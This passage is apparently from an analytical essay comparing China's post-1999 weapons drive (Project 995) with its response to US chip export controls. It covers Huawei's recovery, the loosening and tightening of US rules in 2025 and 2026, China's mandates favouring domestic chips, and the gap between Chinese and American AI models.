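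Buying from Russia protected China against an American cut-off but left it dependent on Russia. A dispute over Chinese copies of Russian fighters held up major arms deals until the two governments settled it in the early 2010s. China came closest to self-reliance in warships. It bought its last foreign one, a Russian Sovremenny-class destroyer, in 2006, and by the 2010s its yards were building Chinese designs with mainly Chinese weapons and sensors, although some engineering parts were still imported or made under foreign licence. China achieved this greater self-reliance by first importing heavily.

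### What attention and money did not fix

Cheung gives China's leaders much of the credit for the successes. When they took personal charge of a project, they could end disputes between offices that would otherwise have delayed it for years. But they could do this only for a few favoured projects, and the system around those projects changed much less.

One or two state corporations dominated each branch of the arms industry. In 1999 the government split the large corporations in two to make them compete, but the new companies mostly did different work, and the aviation pair merged again in 2008. The army paid manufacturers their costs plus a profit of 5 per cent, so a company that let its costs rise earned more. Separate offices handled research, testing, purchasing and maintenance, and they communicated poorly. Cheung thinks this may explain why Hu Jintao, then China's president, appeared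 not to know about the J-20's test flight in January 2011. Corruption was also widespread, though the authorities published too little for outsiders to judge its extent. In 2014 Zhang Youxia, the general who later ran weapons procurement for the CMC, said that institutions had replaced money and technology as the main obstacle to better weapons.

The cyber programme had too little direction. After the bombing, every important part of the PLA began its own cyber work, and Cunningham found that commanders had more freedom with it than with any other information-age weapon. Some units hacked American companies for commercial secrets, apparently without the top leaders' approval. By about 2010 China had itself come to depend on computer networks and had more to fear from retaliation, so its leaders began to tighten control. At the end of 2015 they put the PLA's scattered cyber units into the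 Strategic Support Force, which they disbanded in 2024.

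## Do US chip export controls harden China's resolve in the same way?

No published writer on chip controls seems to have cited Project 995 as a precedent, not even Tai Ming Cheung, the programme's main historian, who has had good opportunities to do so. When an interviewer asked whether American restrictions would hold China back or spur it on, Cheung (2021), in *Tai Ming Cheung on the New Era of Chinese Technology and Innovation*, cited an older example. China depended on Soviet technology in the 1950s and 1960s, but Moscow refused to share the most sensitive kinds, so China developed its own nuclear weapons and satellite. The Chinese call this effort "two bombs, one satellite", and Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, still invokes it in speeches.

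Two years later, at a hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, 2023), Cheung mentioned both subjects without connecting them. He said that Xi headed the group overseeing Project 995, and that fear of being "strangled" by export controls was one reason China was moving from absorbing foreign technology to original research. Anniversary commentary does not make the comparison either. The South China Morning Post's *How the 1999 Belgrade embassy bombing by US was a ‘wake-up’ call* (2024) quotes a retired PLA colonel who thinks the humiliation greatly accelerated military reform, but it does not discuss chips.

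The comparison is an example of a broader argument that outside pressure spurs a country to become self-reliant. This argument combines three claims: pressure makes leaders more determined, it changes the means available to them, and the resulting effort succeeds. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a determined government may still be unable to make the parts it can no longer buy.

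### Pressure with and without a cut-off

The Belgrade bombing gave Jiang a new reason to want advanced weapons, but it did not cut China off from any technology. Western governments had restricted military sales to China since 1989, and Russia kept selling it arms after the attack. The events of 1999 are therefore evidence about political will and little else. Some of the weapons succeeded, but with plenty of foreign help, so their success is a poor guide to what happens when that help stops.

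Chip controls affect China's means of becoming self-reliant in two opposite ways. They keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips and the machines that make them, but they also give Chinese suppliers a captive market. A new chipmaker normally struggles to find buyers because its products are worse than foreign ones. Without buyers, it earns little and doesn't learn what is wrong with its products, so they stay worse. A ban on the foreign product forces customers to use the local one while it improves.

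In *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States*, Lu Feng of Peking University urged Beijing to use this effect. He wanted Chinese chip companies to buy from and sell to one another, and argued that American controls would make that decision easier. A purchasing executive at a large Chinese technology company made a similar point in the Financial Times' *Huawei’s big comeback tests limits of US chip controls* (2026): "Products improve only when more people start to use them and make changes."

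The controls sometimes lead Chinese companies to improve their domestic suppliers themselves. They cut the telecoms company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the world's advanced chips, so Huawei needed another company to package its chips, which means joining several of them into one powerful unit. KrASIA reports that in 2022 Huawei sent engineers to the city of Jiangyin to turn a little-known supplier, SJ Semiconductor, into a serious competitor. Huawei would have had much less reason to do this while TSMC was still taking its orders.

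The Soviet refusal is a closer precedent than Belgrade because, unlike the bombing, it deprived China of technology. But a state needs only a limited number of nuclear weapons and can ignore their cost, while AI companies need hundreds of thousands of chips at a price and quality that let them compete with foreign rivals.

The 1999 case also differs because China's leaders were looking for a way to coerce the United States, and Cunningham does not count AI among the weapons that could provide one. In her theory, such a weapon threatens large-scale damage that is hard to defend against. Its use crosses an important threshold in a limited war, and it shares technology with nuclear forces, so an attack with it could cause unintended nuclear escalation. AI does not meet these criteria because it is a general-purpose technology, which she expects to affect China's conventional, nuclear and information-age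 weapons. She thinks that if AI gave China a large advantage on the conventional battlefield, China might come to rely on winning outright.

Her best candidate for a new leverage deficit since the start of the Ukraine war is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, though she can't confirm that Chinese leaders saw it that way. She does not mention the chip controls that followed two months later. Her theory does not predict that a shortage of AI chips would produce a drive like the one that followed the bombing.

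### What moved after each American measure

China wanted to make its own chips long before the controls. The Jamestown Foundation dates the ambition to a national plan of 1986. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for the chip industry, usually called the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan in its first phase. The Made in China 2025 plan followed a year later. It set targets for domestic chips of 40 per cent by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Defiant Chip Strategy* (2024).

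The first shock came in April 2018, when the US government barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, from buying American products because it had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE halted its main operations within weeks and resumed them only after President Trump agreed to lift the ban. The ban showed that Washington could shut down a large Chinese company by withholding parts. But Chinese officials were already raising money for the Big Fund's second phase early that year, so the ban cannot explain the decision to spend more.

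The US next restricted sales to Huawei, as the Chinese journalist Li Yunshu describes in *华为芯片断供 “卡脖子”倒逼攻坚* (2020). On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 70 affiliates on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply them. In May and August 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American software or equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying the company from 15 September. According to the article's headline, a "chokehold" forces breakthroughs, which is the official Chinese version of the hardening argument.

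Fuller (2021), a specialist on China's chip industry, found that the Huawei sanctions had drawn attention to manufacturing equipment and chip-design software, where China was very weak. Beijing now wanted the whole supply chain at home, not only the chips. Fuller expected that the more companies the sanctions hit, the more local and foreign firms would be willing to help China replace American technology, though he saw no guarantee that the effort would work.

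The broadest measure had the least visible immediate effect. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips, design software and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, published by the Washington research group CSIS, judged China's response in the first few months to be far from equivalent. Bloomberg reported that a subsidy plan worth more than 1 trillion yuan was on hold. China later retaliated with a security review of the American memory-chip maker Micron. CSIS attributes the muted reaction partly to China having begun its response years earlier. That fits the earlier sequence, in which the biggest change of direction followed the Huawei sanctions.

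The Big Fund's second phase, in October 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, and its third, in May 2024, had 344 billion. China-US Focus concludes that the state conceived the programme before the American curbs, which then raised its priority. The increase in funding is consistent with this but is weak evidence on its own, because China was also growing richer and chip factories become more expensive with each generation.

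### Huawei's recovery

People who think the controls backfired usually point to Huawei. *Backfire* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy group ITIF, argues that the company is more innovative than it was before the United States tried to choke its supply chain. On 29 August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, which CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* describes as its dramatic return to 5G smartphones.

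It has since found ways around its lack of the best equipment. China cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, that print the smallest circuits. In May 2026 He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip unit, presented a method of folding circuits into several layers, which adds computing power without shrinking the transistors. Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links hundreds of processors, and the company says the result has more computing power and memory than Nvidia's widely used NVL72. (Nvidia, an American company, is the leading maker of AI chips.)

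Huawei did recover, but its determination predates the sanctions. On the night of the 2019 ban, He Tingbo told her staff in a letter that the company had spent almost a decade preparing for an "extreme survival scenario" and had developed backup chips across its range. *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, traces this backup strategy to the early 2000s. The ban forced Huawei to sell products that contained the backup chips.

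The recovery was also not entirely home-made. ChinaTalk wrote in 2025 that TSMC had almost certainly been misled about who the customer was when it manufactured Huawei's Ascend AI chips. RUSI estimates that the sanctions delayed Huawei's 5G phone chip by years. The folding method will not be ready for AI processors until 2030, by He's own timetable.

### What happened when Washington relented

The United States loosened some of its chip export controls in 2025 and 2026, which provides the best evidence on whether China would ease its push for self-reliance if the controls ended. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the export rules. It reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

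Beijing restricted purchases of the chips when they became available again. In September China's internet regulator ordered large internet companies to stop buying Nvidia processors, citing security concerns, and by November the government had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington research group. In January 2026 the United States opened the way to sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. China approved no imports until August, when it let in the first deliveries for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

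*U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) makes the strongest case for keeping the controls. It argues that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a weakness more than a decade ago. Since then, they have funded domestic production while letting companies use American chips until domestic ones are good enough. They know Washington could change its mind at any time, so a pause in the controls does not persuade them to stop funding domestic production. On this account, strict controls would add little to China's determination but would slow its AI development.

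China's conduct since 2025 supports this argument, but its leaders may distrust American supplies partly because of what happened to ZTE and Huawei. If so, the early controls did harden their resolve, and lifting later ones can't undo that. This makes the evidence a better argument for keeping the controls now than for having imposed them. China may also have held back the H200 to gain leverage in negotiations, or to protect its own manufacturers' sales.

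### The rules now in force

Under the US rule of January 2026, officials review case by case any application to sell China chips up to roughly the level of the H200. Exporters must show that US supply is sufficient, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, requires an outside laboratory to test every shipment. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the chips also incur a 25 per cent duty when they pass through the United States, and officials will normally refuse re-exports from other countries. Guidance of 31 May clarified that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need licences too (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026).

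Until November, Chinese companies could still rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a new rule that makes it harder for data centres anywhere to rent chips to them. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use TSMC. Data-centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

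Direct sales have stopped as well. In the third quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

China's rules favour its own suppliers. Besides the ban in state-funded data centres and the import licences for the H200, the government has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, Bresnick reports. It has also told chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. These orders give Chinese suppliers a larger captive market than the American controls created.

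### How many chips, and how good?

Domestic products had passed 50 per cent of China's AI-chip market by July 2026, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). In September Huawei's Eric Xu said that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, though Huawei conceded that figures for Nvidia's share were hard to collect (*Глава Huawei*, ServerNews, 2026). The Financial Times found that almost every Chinese maker of AI chips was sold out.

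The totals are still small. Bresnick gives a reported figure of 750,000 for Huawei's output of its newest AI chips in 2026, which amounts to less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. The comparison leaves out Huawei's older chips and those of other Chinese companies, so the national share is higher. But Chinese designers depend heavily on one manufacturer, SMIC, for advanced production. *华为43%，寒武11%* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site TMTPost, describes 15 companies competing for SMIC's advanced capacity, of which Huawei has 43 per cent and its rival Cambricon 11 per cent. More money and orders cannot quickly relieve the shortage, because the controls restrict the machines SMIC would need to expand.

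The Financial Times puts China's AI chips at least two generations behind Nvidia's best, although in some respects they beat the Nvidia chips that China is allowed to buy. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027 and is still expected to trail Nvidia's top products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chinese start-ups hope to match Nvidia's B200, a 2024 chip, in mid-2027 at the earliest.

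These numbers support the view that controls buy time. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of Western controls on technology sales to the Soviet Union, reports that in 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of the controls thought those on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The study gives two reasons to doubt that the United States can repeat even this. Chinese companies are good at using the foreign technology they obtain, whereas the Soviet economy was bad at it, and controls tend to leak more as the list of banned goods grows.

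### Why the small gap between AI models does not settle it

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. At first glance, such a small gap suggests that the export controls have failed.

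But Chinese companies can build good models without Chinese chips. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous in early 2025 on Nvidia hardware, and Bresnick reports that ByteDance and Alibaba train theirs on advanced American chips in other countries. The startup Zhipu AI has trained a model on domestic chips, but Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models. The three-month gap therefore partly reflects the loopholes that Washington tried to close in November. Benchmarks also don't measure how many people a country has enough chips to serve.

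Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can save much of the work of reaching the same level independently. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, China's position depends on access to American models as well as American chips, and a rival could restrict both. Even if the other two are right and Chinese engineers have done more of the work themselves, that would not show that the controls made them do it.
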